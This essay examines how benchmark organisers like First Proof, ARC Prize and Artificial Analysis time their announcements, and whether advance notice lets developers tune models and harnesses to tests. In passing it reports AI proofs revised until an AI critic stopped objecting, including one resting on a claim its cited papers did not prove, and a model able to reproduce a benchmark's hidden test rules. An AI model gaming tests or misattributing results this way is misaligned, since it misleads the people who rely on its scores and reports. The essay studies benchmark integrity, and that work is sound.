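The team asked mathematicians, mainly at ETH Zurich, for open problems and rehearsed on 33, including three public ones. They ran three problems one at a time, then three batches of ten, fixing bugs and adjusting prompts as they went. Three problems in the first batch hit software errors. For the last batch, the team raised the maximum number of drafts from 10 to 200 so that the system would, in effect, keep working until the 24 hours were up. At about $213 a problem, the rehearsals cost roughly $7,000,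 more than twice the official run's $3,186. A team that learned of the test a week beforehand could hardly have collected the problems, let alone run them and waited for mathematicians to comment.

The software was still unreliable despite all this preparation. ProofCouncil returned nothing for problem 6 because requests to OpenAI's model kept timing out and the harness never recovered. The Momus team reported that similar faults had corrupted at least four of its calls. GPT-5.5 Pro's answer to problem 6 came from a separate retry. When announcing a date, an organiser could also schedule a joint rehearsal on its own machines and set a rule for who gets a second try when a connection fails.

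The organisers also needed time to recruit referees. A date was enough to book a building, but contributors suggested suitable referees for their problems, so nobody could invite a specialist in tropical geometry, for example, until there was at least a candidate problem in that field. The organisers solicited and chose problems between March and May, and the referees met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June. Many referees therefore probably had a few weeks' notice rather than the twelve that the March announcement seems to offer. This weakens the argument that graders can commit themselves before the details exist.

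The 30 referees, three for each problem, read 39 solutions under randomly assigned animal names. Each solution received two or three reports, so there were between 78 and 117 in total, or about three or four per referee. Abouzaid and colleagues also had a way to settle the kind of disagreement that divided Google's experts. If a proof contained an error, the referee had to decide whether a competent mathematician could fix it so reliably that nobody would need to check the repair. If so, the proof needed minor revisions, and otherwise major ones.

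By June the organisers had set up a nonprofit foundation and raised money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the AI for Math Fund, as well as unrestricted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each referee received a modest research grant. The companies' donations are awkward because OpenAI had a system in the test and Anthropic entered one in the next round. The organisers say that no company money pays the editorial board or the foundation's directors, and the referees did not know which system had written which proof.

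The organisers only partly succeeded in trying out the problems under zero data retention. In the last week of April, the problems' authors gave about 20 candidates, by Gilbert's count, to several models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic through a service that guaranteed those terms, with a 30-minute limit. None of the models solved any of the ten problems that made the final set. But GPT-5.5 Pro still wasn't available on those terms after six weeks of public notice, so the organisers left it out. It then powered the three highest-placed systems in the test.

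On 10 June the organisers reported that seven of the ten problems had at least one solution that passed, meaning it was essentially flawless or needed minor revisions. Nature called the round the first to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. ProofCouncil did best, with six passes. It spent the most on problem 4, $951, but the referees rejected the result. No other system made substantial progress on that problem either.

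### Round three: a window first, then a penalty

The report of 10 June also gave August to October as the period for the third round, said the process would probably be similar, and scheduled the details for 20 July. The tests ran from 2 to 5 October, so entrants had 114 days' notice of the round. If the details came out on schedule, entrants had them for 74 days, almost exactly as long as in round two, and the date-only stage added 40 days before that.

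Besides the date, developers had plenty to work with during those 40 days. They had the ten problems from each earlier round, with human solutions, and the referees' comments on 39 AI proofs. They also had the source code of the harnesses, so a new team could start from the best one. From 17 June the organisers began releasing extra problems for the public to try. First Proof publishes all this so that others can check its results, but developers can also use each round to practise for the next.

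In its press release of 14 October, First Proof (2026) reported results for five systems. ProofCouncil answered nine problems correctly, and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newer model, answered seven when tested alone. Every problem was solved by at least one system. Humanize, a harness built on the open-weight model Kimi K3, solved none, at a cost of about $2,000. The proofs known to the organisers were now up to 12 pages long. Thirty reviewers met at Carnegie Mellon University on 8 and 9 October, as many as in round two, so the longer public notice didn't produce a larger panel, though nothing suggests that the organisers wanted one.

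The release also says that this round introduced negative scores, to encourage systems to give no answer in place of a wrong one. In round two a wrong proof had cost nothing. If a correct proof now earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and a blank scores 0, a system with a chance p of being right should answer when

p − (1 − p) > 0,

which means when p is above one half. These weights are only an illustration, but any penalty of this kind creates such a threshold.

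ProofCouncil's results from round two show how much a team could gain by knowing the rule. The harness submitted nine proofs, of which six passed, so with the weights above it would have scored 6 − 3 = 3. Its critic wrongly rejected the proof for problem 3 and wrongly accepted the one for problem 8. If the critic judged the rest correctly, submitting only the proofs it accepted would have meant five good proofs and one bad one, for a score of 4. Making the critic more accurate takes much longer than changing that setting, which takes minutes, so to change the setting a team needs to hear of a penalty before it hands over its system but not months before.

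It is not clear when the entrants learned of the penalty. First Proof's release gives no date for the rule, and its *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) describes separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution without mentioning a penalty. The June report had led entrants to expect much the same process as before. First Proof would most naturally have announced the change with the details due on 20 July, but it may have told the teams privately. Anthropic's harness, Siege, left some problems unanswered, but this is weak evidence that the team knew about the penalty. Aletheia had also withheld answers to four problems in February, when there was no penalty, because its designers thought mathematicians would prefer a system that admits when it can't solve a problem.

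The October release gave a January window for round four and announced one change. Open-weight and closed systems will have separate tests so that the organisers can find out how the open-weight ones fail. Entrants had 11 to 13 weeks' notice, depending on the exact date. A team working with an open-weight model learned that it would no longer compete directly with GPT-6 Astra, but not whether its problems would be easier, which it would need to know before choosing what to practise on.

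### Why the higher scores don't measure tuning

The best score rose from six to nine, but too much else changed between the rounds to credit the four months of preparation. OpenAI had replaced GPT-5.5 Pro with GPT-6 Astra, the problems were new, and the organisers had changed the page limit and the scoring. Longer proofs probably made the problems harder, and a penalty should lead systems to withhold some correct answers, so those two changes would tend to lower the count. Nobody tested the old systems on the new problems, or the new systems on a fresh set written to match the old one.

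Even the size of the rise is uncertain. First Proof says that ProofCouncil and the OpenAI model each solved two more problems than before, which implies round-two totals of seven and five, respectively. Schmitt and colleagues count six for ProofCouncil and, excluding problem 6, four of nine for the OpenAI model. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gave the best result as "six or seven".

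With ten problems in each round, luck could account for a good deal of the difference. Take the score of seven, so that ProofCouncil failed on four problems out of twenty across the two rounds. If its chances had been the same in both, at least three of the four failures would have fallen in the earlier round with probability

(120 × 10 + 210) ÷ 4845 ≈ 0.29.

The denominator, 4845, is the number of ways to choose four problems out of twenty, and the numerator counts the choices that put three or four of them in the earlier round. With a June score of six, the same calculation gives about 0.15.

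The gap between ProofCouncil and the plain OpenAI model is more informative, because both faced the same problems on the same terms. ProofCouncil led by two in both June and October. If its developers had spent the summer fitting the harness closely to First Proof, that lead should have grown, though the maximum of ten left room for it to grow by only one. The rise in scores therefore seems more likely to have come from a better underlying model, or from easier problems, than from harness tuning. This comparison cannot show whether OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on research proofs with First Proof in mind, since that would have raised both systems' scores.

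In June the referees complained at length about citations. Some proofs followed a published paper almost line by line without mentioning it, and others cited papers that did not contain the claimed result. Three of ProofCouncil's nine solutions and two of GPT-5.5 Pro's ten had no such fault, according to the table in the June report. In October, when attribution was scored separately, reviewers found the citations adequate in seven of ProofCouncil's ten solutions and four of GPT-6 Astra's. ProofCouncil's lead, as a harness, over the plain model grew from about one solution to three. The two rounds judged citations by different standards and the numbers are small, but this pattern is what we would expect if developers read the complaints and worked on citations, as the referees had asked.

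### Is a harness for proofs a way of gaming the test?

ProofCouncil is a harness that its developers tuned in the weeks before a known test to produce the kind of answer the test required. But the benchmark is meant to tell mathematicians what AI can do for their research, and a system that writes more correct proofs is useful to them. The worked example's v, the share of the tuned gain that reflects real ability, is therefore probably high here.

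The best evidence comes from the rehearsals, which included 30 problems that mathematicians had contributed because they wanted the answers. They reviewed 21 of the results. Five were complete solutions, two looked promising but needed more checking, eight contained useful partial progress, four made little headway, and two solved an easier problem than the one posed. The reviewers found no false proofs among those claiming to solve the stated problem. The success rate is lower than at First Proof, but these problems had no known solutions, while every First Proof problem had a known solution a few pages long. The team didn't report running GPT-5.5 Pro alone on the 30 problems, so the results show that the harness is useful outside the test, but not how much it adds there.

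Other teams can also use the work, because the university harnesses are open source and Anthropic lists the skill behind Siege in its public collection of plug-ins. Mathematicians would get much less from a model company that secretly trained on olympiad problems.

A harness score can mislead people about price and credit. ProofCouncil's two extra problems cost about $1,500 each in June and about $930 each in October, on top of the plain model's bill. A mathematician with $20 to spend will get GPT-6 Astra's results, not ProofCouncil's. First Proof therefore tests the plain model alongside the harness and publishes both bills. An organiser who expects tuned entries could require the same of everyone.

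A subtler risk is that these harnesses revise a proof until an AI critic has no more objections, which favours correct proofs but also proofs that merely look correct to an AI. The June referees noticed that AI solutions often explained the routine steps in great detail but gave little detail on the hardest one. ProofCouncil's answer to problem 8 relied on a technical claim that the papers it cited did not prove, and the critic accepted it. Schmitt and colleagues later showed the same proof to GPT-5.5 Pro again. The model identified part of the critical passage as the weak point but still recommended only minor revisions. It recommended major revisions only after seeing the human solution, which a mathematician working on an open problem would not have.

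## ARC-AGI-3: a year's notice with sample games

The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation (ARC Prize) launched ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026 and disclosed much more beforehand than First Proof did. By August 2025, developers knew the launch year, the task type and the outline of the scoring rule, and could play three sample games. If early disclosure leads developers to tune heavily for a test, the ARC-AGI-3 results ought to show it.

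The test consists of short video games without instructions. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, can press a few keys or click on a cell, and has to find out what those actions do and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and the later ones build on what the player learned earlier. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the human score as 100%, but this means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

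Systems earn more for solving a level in fewer actions. If a typical successful first-time player needs h actions and the system needs a, its score for the level is

min(1.15, h/a)².

A system that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25% for that level, and one that needs four times as many gets about 6%. Testers stop a system once it has used five times as many actions as the person. In a five-level game, the last level counts five times as much as the first. The final score is the average over all games.

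### What developers knew before the launch

ARC Prize began developing the test in early 2025 and released a preview on 17 July. Its pre-launch page, also called *ARC-AGI-3*, gave 2026 as the launch year and about 100 as the planned number of games. In one of the three preview games, the player carries a symbol across a map and has to transform it on the way. In another, the player matches patterns, and in the third, the player shifts volume between objects until they reach set heights.

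ARC Prize ran a 30-day contest with the preview. Developers could train their systems on the public games, and ARC Prize scored the systems on three hidden ones. It received 12 entries and tested 8. Tufa Labs won with a score of 12.58%, using a small neural network that learned which actions changed the screen and tried those more often. The network completed 18 levels but used 255,964 actions. *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (ARC Prize, 2025) acknowledges that some of the games were too easy to beat by random search.

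The preview probably helped the organisers at least as much as the entrants. They added an undo button, made it clearer which actions each game allowed, and began work on a version that developers could run offline. For the full test, they accepted a level only if a random player would beat it no more than once in 10,000 attempts. Early notice is usually meant to give entrants and graders time to plan, and here it also let the organisers find faults before any official score depended on them. They could find these faults, and learn about random search, only because they published games as well as a date.

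In November 2025 ARC Prize announced donations from five AI companies to pay for more and better games, software and wider access for researchers. It said donations do not influence testing, and it recruited a panel of academics to audit the process. Like First Proof, ARC Prize now takes money from companies whose systems it tests. Nothing in the announcement suggests donors saw the private games.

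The ARC Prize also gave contestants a full schedule for 2026, with the start on 25 March, interim prizes at the end of June and September, final submissions due on 2 November and results on 4 December. Anyone who joined at the start had more than seven months to prepare a final submission.

### Why most of the games are private

The designers believe that developers had already undermined ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, intentionally or not, by training models on similar puzzles. Their technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, explains how a developer could do this without seeing any private puzzles. The developer asks a model to invent and solve puzzles of the same kind, checks the answers automatically, and trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. After millions of puzzles, almost any private puzzle will resemble one the model has practised, so it can score well with little of the adaptability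 the test is meant to measure. The designers' main evidence, Gemini 3's use of ARC's colour codes, suggests heavy exposure to ARC but doesn't show how much that exposure raised its score.

A result from December 2026 suggests how much training on similar puzzles can raise a score. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. The winning score in 2025 was 24.03%, although on a different set of tasks. Such a small model can't have absorbed much general knowledge, so its score probably came mostly from training on puzzles of this type.

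ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 private ones, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had roughly ten public tasks for every private one. ARC Prize sends 55 of the private games, called semi-private, to outside companies' models during testing and accepts a small risk of a leak. It keeps the other 55 for the contest and shares them with very few partners. The public games leave out most of the private games' mechanics and are deliberately easier.

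The designers also tried to make the games differ from one another, so that practising on one would help less with the next. They judged two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined.

Contestants' reports suggest that the unrepresentative samples did make tuning harder. ARC Prize noted that one winner of its June 2026 interim prize had found local checks on the public games a poor guide to the leaderboard. That entrant built extra machinery for generating and comparing possible actions, but its best run had all of it switched off. Tufa Labs, which came first, found that hand-made tools made its model worse. These are the impressions of a few contestants who used small open-weight models, so they don't show whether a large company would have had the same trouble.

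ARC Prize tries to discount two kinds of preparation in its official scores. Some systems do well because their designers know the public games, so the official leaderboard leaves out scores on those games. To show why, ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying people's moves. Other systems do well because their designers built them for ARC-AGI-3 in general. For official scores, ARC Prize therefore tests commercial models through their ordinary interfaces, with the same short prompt for all and no harness made for the games. Developers can post other results on a community leaderboard, but ARC Prize doesn't normally check them.

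This policy excludes most harness tuning but not training on the test task. A model trained on thousands of imitation games would still qualify if its developer offered it to the public as a general-purpose model. The designers promise to discount such gains only "to the extent possible", and they have little chance of detecting them without the developer's training data.

### How far public scores exceed private ones

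Researchers can look for overfitting by running the same system on public and private tasks. Land (2026) did this in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, using a harness that collects up to 29 candidate answers from several models and uses other models to choose between them. The harness scored 76.11% on the public tasks in Land's own test and 72.9% on the semi-private tasks when ARC Prize ran it.

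The gap of 3.2 points is too small to mean much. Each set has 120 tasks, so the standard error of the difference is about

√(0.761 × 0.239 ÷ 120 + 0.729 × 0.271 ÷ 120) ≈ 0.056,

or 5.6 points. Even if the harness were equally good at both sets, chance would often produce a gap this large. The result is evidence against heavy memorisation of the public tasks, since that would have opened a much wider gap. It says little about practice on the task type, which would raise both scores.

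The gaps between public and semi-private scores are larger on ARC-AGI-3. In the official tests of July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. But the designers deliberately made the public games easier, so we would expect even a model that had never seen them to score higher on them.

Scores on the public games soon stopped being informative. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a harness called Schema, which makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game and plan with it. They reported 98.98% on the public games with two Claude models and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores are this high partly because, when a game's score was below 80, they ran it again with a stronger model or setting and kept the higher score. They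 didn't report a score on the private games, so it isn't clear how much of the gain would carry over.

### The argument over a fair harness

In the official tests, the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record of a game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. OpenAI argued that this setup made the model look much worse than it was, and reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, compaction, summarises a long history instead of deleting the oldest parts.

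Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. It completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official tests. The scoring rule magnifies such improvements. If a model can already solve a level, using 42% fewer actions triples its score on that level, up to the cap.

OpenAI did not design these settings for the games, and any customer can use them, so this is not harness tuning in the usual sense. However, OpenAI looked for a problem because the score was low. A company has little reason to investigate a high score, so such reruns will tend to raise published scores even when each one is justified.

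The comparison with rivals was also disputed. OpenAI's 38.3% was higher than the 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had just scored, but it came from the easier public games. Opus 5's score presumably came from the semi-private games, since it was about four times Sol's score on those. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* raises a concern in OpenAI's favour, that the official harness may have used an older OpenAI-style interface without features that Claude's interface already offered.

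François Chollet, the test's creator, replied that ARC Prize would not accept harnesses designed for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He would accept general settings that any customer could use, if testers reported the settings and the cost. He acknowledged that different settings for different companies could make the comparison less equal. In September ARC Prize began to report two scores. One uses its standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other is measured with a "provider adapter", which uses the company's own memory features.

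The original case for refusing harnesses was weaker than ARC Prize made it sound. The technical report cites a test of a harness from Duke University, whose developers had seen only three games. In a variant of a game outside those three, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it, which suggests that the harness carried over to at least one new game. In another game outside the three, the model scored 0% both ways. ARC Prize concluded that such harnesses don't carry over to new games. The Duke harness let the model search its history with code. Alexis Fox, who had worked on the harness, and co-authors won ARC Prize's top paper award in December for a method based on the same idea, according to Faisal.

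The choice of harness can change both the scores and the ranking of the leading models. The table gives the scores over time, and where the set of games is known, it is the semi-private set.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
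| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra was 20 points ahead of Gemini 4 Argon with the standard harness but less than 3 points ahead with the adapter. The adapter score is probably the better guide to how well a model will work in its maker's own products. The standard score is better for comparing models under identical conditions, though it penalises a model whose maker trained it to rely on its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra prominently featured the 99.9% figure, according to EconoTimes (2026).

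OpenAI published its objection four months after the launch, although the sample games had been public for a year. An organiser could avoid much of this delay by asking each company to run its models on the sample games with the official harness before launch and report any problems by a fixed date.

### Near-zero scores after eight months' notice

When the test launched, developers had already had the three preview games for eight months. ARC Prize reported that leading AI systems scored 0.26%, and the technical report lists four models with scores between 0.10% and 0.50%. These low scores may not mean that the long notice did little harm.

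The strongest support for this comes from ARC Prize's spring analysis, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which examines 160 recordings of the models' play and reasoning. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. Both repeatedly mistook the games for older ones such as Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, the preview game with the map, as if it were Breakout and scored 0%. Anyone could have played ls20 since July 2025, but a model that had practised on it should at least have recognised it.

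But this suggests that OpenAI had not tuned GPT-5.5 for the games, so its low score is little evidence of what tuning could achieve. OpenAI may have collected most of the training data before the preview, or decided that three games were too few to justify the work. Its rivals may also have waited for the full test, since an official score would bring them publicity and none existed before March.

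The scoring rule also hides small gains. Suppose a model solves the first level of every five-level game but needs three times as many actions as a person. The first level counts for 1/15 of the game, so the model's total score is

1/15 × (1/3)² ≈ 0.7%.

That is higher than any model's official score at launch. So a developer could have used the sample games to teach a model the controls and what a typical first level looks like, and the model would still have scored under 1%.

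The preview contest suggests that preparation could raise scores. Tufa Labs took only 30 days to build a system that scored 12.58% on hidden games, about 25 times the best launch score. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the preview had only three hidden games and the organisers later rejected levels that random search could beat. Still, Tufa designed its system for these games, while the models tested at launch were not supposed to be designed for them.

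### From 0.43% to 99.9% in four months

The rapid rise between May and September suggests instead that companies started tuning once the full test was out. They then had 25 sample games, enough to show the format well, and could have made imitations using the method the designers describe. They also had a strong motive, as OpenAI's public defence of its 7.8% score shows.

The timing is equally consistent with a general improvement in AI models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a model that seems to work out each game as it plays. Astra invented a compact notation for each game's objects and rules and used it to plan several moves ahead. In a separate test that allowed it to run code, it wrote a program to navigate a maze, then added others for fighting guards and predicting patrols. With the provider adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96%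 of levels. A model that had only memorised the sample games could hardly have done this on private games with different mechanics.

However, a model that had practised on thousands of varied imitation games might have played much as Astra did if its developer had rewarded it for taking concise notes, testing rules and planning efficiently. Recordings of the games can't show whether a model is good at unfamiliar situations in general or only at unfamiliar games in this format.

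Memory also accounts for part of the rise. Astra's score increased by 37 points when ARC Prize let it keep its reasoning, with no change to the model. The jump from 7.8% in July to 99.9% in September therefore combines a better model with a better harness, and earlier models might also have scored much higher with that harness. With the standard harness, the increase was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large, though that harness may have lowered the older models' scores more.

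OpenAI's examples from other games offer some evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, has wider ability. It finished Pokémon FireRed, a long game, and won a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended. But these games contain text and familiar ideas that ARC-AGI-3 avoids, and Sol played them with different harnesses, so these results don't prove that its official score was too low.

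Even if tuning caused the rise, the early announcement was not necessarily to blame. Every developer had more than five months with the 25 public games between the launch in March and Astra's result in September, and would have had the same time if ARC Prize had kept the project secret until launch day. The preview could have given developers a head start, for example by letting them build tools to generate imitation games, but no company has said it did.

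ARC Prize could test part of this by running GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the semi-private games with the provider adapter, if OpenAI still offers them. This would separate the effect of the harness from the effect of the newer model. ARC Prize could also check for tuning by commissioning a small set of tasks that require exploration and planning in a different format, such as operating an unfamiliar machine through typed commands. If Astra beat Sol by a wide margin there too, most of its progress was probably general, but if its lead almost disappeared, practice on the game format would be the likelier explanation.

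### The 2026 contest and a fourth version

The contest results of 4 December show what developers can do when a test's format is public and the rules allow them to build for it. Four teams scored above 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, according to Faisal. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, up from a winning score of 24.03% the year before. The contest also grew. *ARC Prize 2025* reported 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams, while the two contests of 2026 drew 98,208 entries from 8,466 teams. The higher score reflects better AI models, another year of work on the same kind of puzzle and many more entrants, but nobody has measured how much each contributed.

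Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with a score of 72.56%, after winning the preview contest and the June prize. It had worked on these games since the first month they were available, which may have helped, but a team good enough to win in 2025 would be a likely winner in 2026 even without a head start. The $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed.

ARC Prize is developing ARC-AGI-4 and hopes to launch it in the first quarter of 2027. It says the test will require new ideas, whereas earlier versions could be solved by applying known ones. In September it was considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves. Developers know roughly when the test will appear and what it is for, but not its task type or scoring rule. The announcement is therefore much closer to a date-only one than the ARC-AGI-3 preview was.

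Case and Danger have already started designing for ARC-AGI-4. Their paper, *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, presents a puzzle-solving program that uses no neural networks and includes design sketches for extending it to ARC-AGI-4. They have no sample tasks to try the design on, so they can't yet tell whether it suits the test.

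## What organisers disclose, and whether safeguards should wait

First Proof and ARC Prize explain their tests at unusual length, so they don't show what organisers ordinarily do. A Stanford survey covers what other organisers publish, and a second survey covers which benchmarks developers choose to advertise.

### What organisers publish and what developers advertise

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues divide a benchmark into content and design. The content is the questions, the answer key, the rule for matching answers to the key and the formula that combines the results into a score. The design is the ability the benchmark claims to measure and the evidence that it does so. They recommend keeping the content private and publishing the design.

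Truong and colleagues compare five tests. Their model is the SAT, the US college admission exam, whose organisers keep current questions secret but publish its specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. NIST also keeps the data for its face recognition test from entrants. Stanford publishes everything about its own benchmark, HELM, which makes it easy to check and to train on. The company Scale AI discloses little about its benchmark, SEAL, beyond broad task categories. Chatbot Arena falls in between, because visitors keep supplying new prompts. Truong and colleagues picked these cases as illustrations and rated them by judgement, so the comparison doesn't show how common each policy is.

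The recommendation is unclear about scoring rules. Truong and colleagues count the rule as content, which should stay private, but they also list scoring criteria among the things that organisers should publish. One of the economic models they cite suggests a compromise. The tester names two possible sets of weights for the parts of a test and says that it will choose between them at random, so the people tested have to prepare for both. This can work better than full disclosure when the people tested dislike risk and know their own strengths better than the tester does.

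Truong and colleagues also explain why AI tests are harder to keep secret than exams. A student remembers only a few questions, but an organiser who tests a commercial model has to send every question to the company's servers. The recommendation doesn't cover who receives the questions or how long they keep them, because those facts are neither content nor design. It also doesn't cover when an organiser should publish.

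Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected every benchmark that 11 AI developers mentioned in their launch announcements in 2025. They found 231 benchmarks across 139 model releases, though 27 of the releases mentioned none. Of the benchmarks, 63.2% were each used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. A few, such as GPQA Diamond and AIME 2025, were popular with many developers.

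With so many tests to choose from, a developer can advertise those on which its model happened to do well, which takes even less work than tuning. An organiser who announces a date and then tests all the leading models makes this harder, because readers can see a low score that the developer left out. But Baack and colleagues counted only the tests reported in press releases and blog posts. Developers often report more in their technical documents, so the figures probably understate how much the developers' testing overlaps.

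The survey also found that 43.9% of the benchmarks' authors worked in industry and 39.0% in academia. Among the 2025 benchmarks that Western developers used, the industry share was 64.5%. Not all of these authors worked for companies that build models, but readers of a score increasingly need to know whether a company whose model is being tested also has the questions.

### Three announcements in 2026

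The Ramanujan Machine, a project that uses computers to search for formulas for mathematical constants, ran a contest from 1 July to 1 August 2026. Entrants had to prove formulas that the organisers supplied, some of which nobody had yet proved. The organisers had already proved the rest and posted those proofs in encrypted form, as First Proof did.

The Ramanujan Machine (2026) dealt with the shortage of graders by giving first priority to machine-checked proofs, for instance in Lean, and second priority to derivations in established algebra software. The organisers promised to read ordinary written proofs only "when possible". Entrants could use established software only if it had been public before 1 July, which stopped them from relying on a new, untested program. The organisers also published the time and hash of each entry, so entrants can later show that a proof is the one they submitted.

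About 160 entries arrived, around 30 of them on the last day and a dozen in the last ten minutes before the deadline. At First Proof's rate of two or three reports per solution, referees would have had to write 320 to 480 reports, though some entries were duplicates or revisions. An organiser who can accept machine-checked proofs therefore has less need to book referees months ahead. But the test then favours developers who have practised writing such proofs, and they can start practising as soon as they hear of the rule. It isn't clear how long before 1 July the organisers announced the rule.

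Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, announced its new test in almost the reverse order. Its Intelligence Index combines several benchmarks into one score. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.2, which raised the weight of tests with private questions or answers from 20% to 40%. It said version 5 was coming and would raise the share again, but gave no date. Version 4.3, released a few days later as part of the same transition, raised the share to 45%. Version 5 followed on 27 October with 60%. Developers had known about this safeguard for 53 days but were not told the release date in advance.

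They could also guess much of the content. According to the weights Artificial Analysis (2026) published at the launch, four tests carried over from version 4.3 made up 35% of the new index, and revised versions of three familiar tests made up another 35%. The remaining 30% came from adding Terminal-Bench-Science, which sets scientific research tasks at the command line, and FrontierCode 2.0, Cognition's private programming test, released earlier the same day. A developer preparing in September could therefore work on most of the components, but would not have known how much each counted.

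| Test | Public beforehand | Public on the day | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramanujan Challenge | Dates, accepted kinds of proof, software rule | The formulas | The known proofs, for a short period |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | The existence of an earlier version | Number of tasks, grading standard, first scores | The tasks |
| Intelligence Index v5 | A rising private share, many of the component tests | Full list of tests, weights, first scores | Questions or answers for 60% of the weight |

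### Why Kimi K3.1 Pro lost its place

The new index particularly lowered the standing of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, had introduced the week before. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page shows it in fourth place on version 4.3.2 with 55 points, 3 behind the leader. On version 5 it scored 46, 12 behind the leader. Pearl (2026), in *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated*, reported that it had dropped to ninth and linked the fall to the private questions, which make it harder to prepare a model on old test material. These results might suggest that Moonshot had tuned Kimi for the public tests, but they don't prove it.

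The lower score and rank don't prove it. New versions of the index often lower scores. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 fell from 64.9 in June to 50 on version 4.3 in September, and Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, fell from 57 in July to 44. Ranks can also rise when the model stays the same. *한국 온 조지 카메론 AA 창업자 "AAII 개편, 모티프 독파모 탈락과 무관"* (장, 2026) notes that GPT-6 Astra ranked below Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 on 3 September and rose to second overall a day later, when version 4.2 came out. Artificial Analysis co-founder George Cameron, interviewed in the article, called such movements natural because the index has to change as models learn to do new things.

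It is more useful to look at where Kimi lost ground. Artificial Analysis found its largest deficits on Terminal-Bench-Science and on HLE-Diamond, a revised selection from a well-known set of expert questions called Humanity's Last Exam. Neither belongs to the private 60%. Kimi scored 34% and 37% on these tests, compared with 59% and 68% for Claude Opus 5.5, the overall leader. Multiplying each difference by the test's weight gives

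0.15 × (59 − 34) + 0.10 × (68 − 37) = 6.85.

So nearly 7 of the 12 points between Kimi and the leader came from tests whose questions were not private. Humanity's Last Exam had been public since early 2025, and a developer tuning heavily would be unlikely to have overlooked it. Pearl also reports another explanation from the physicist Stephen Hsu, who had been talking to Chinese AI companies and said they had not prioritised mathematics and science.

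The programming scores give more reason for suspicion. Kimi came first on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with 67%, and *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* had found that the model could reproduce rules from that benchmark's hidden tests. On the private FrontierCode 2.0, Opus 5.5 scored 46%. The best open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 28%, which implies that Kimi did no better. We would expect this pattern from tuning to one public benchmark, but the two tests also reward different work. FrontierCode measures whether a project's maintainers would accept a change to their code, and a single serious fault reduces a task's score to zero.

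Moonshot's models can also do well on unseen material. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) ranked the older Kimi K3 second on AA-Briefcase, a private test of office work, with a rating of 1543 against 1574 for Fable 5. The evidence therefore suggests some tuning for Terminal-Bench and a real weakness in science, and the weakness probably lowered Kimi's score more.

Artificial Analysis has made a better check possible by calibrating the public questions in AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge, to give the same results as the private ones. If a later model scores clearly higher on the public questions than on the private ones, its developer has probably trained it on the public set, deliberately or not. Training on factual questions in general would raise both scores, so this comparison would not detect it.

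### The case for publishing safeguards with the date

An organiser can thus keep its questions private and still explain how it protects them. There is a simple argument for giving that explanation when it announces the date.

1. Knowing who holds the questions, how long they may keep them and who runs the test does not help a developer tune.
2. Outsiders need these facts before the test, because they have to plan their checks.

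If both premises are true, an organiser gains nothing by holding these facts back until it has settled the task type and scoring rule.

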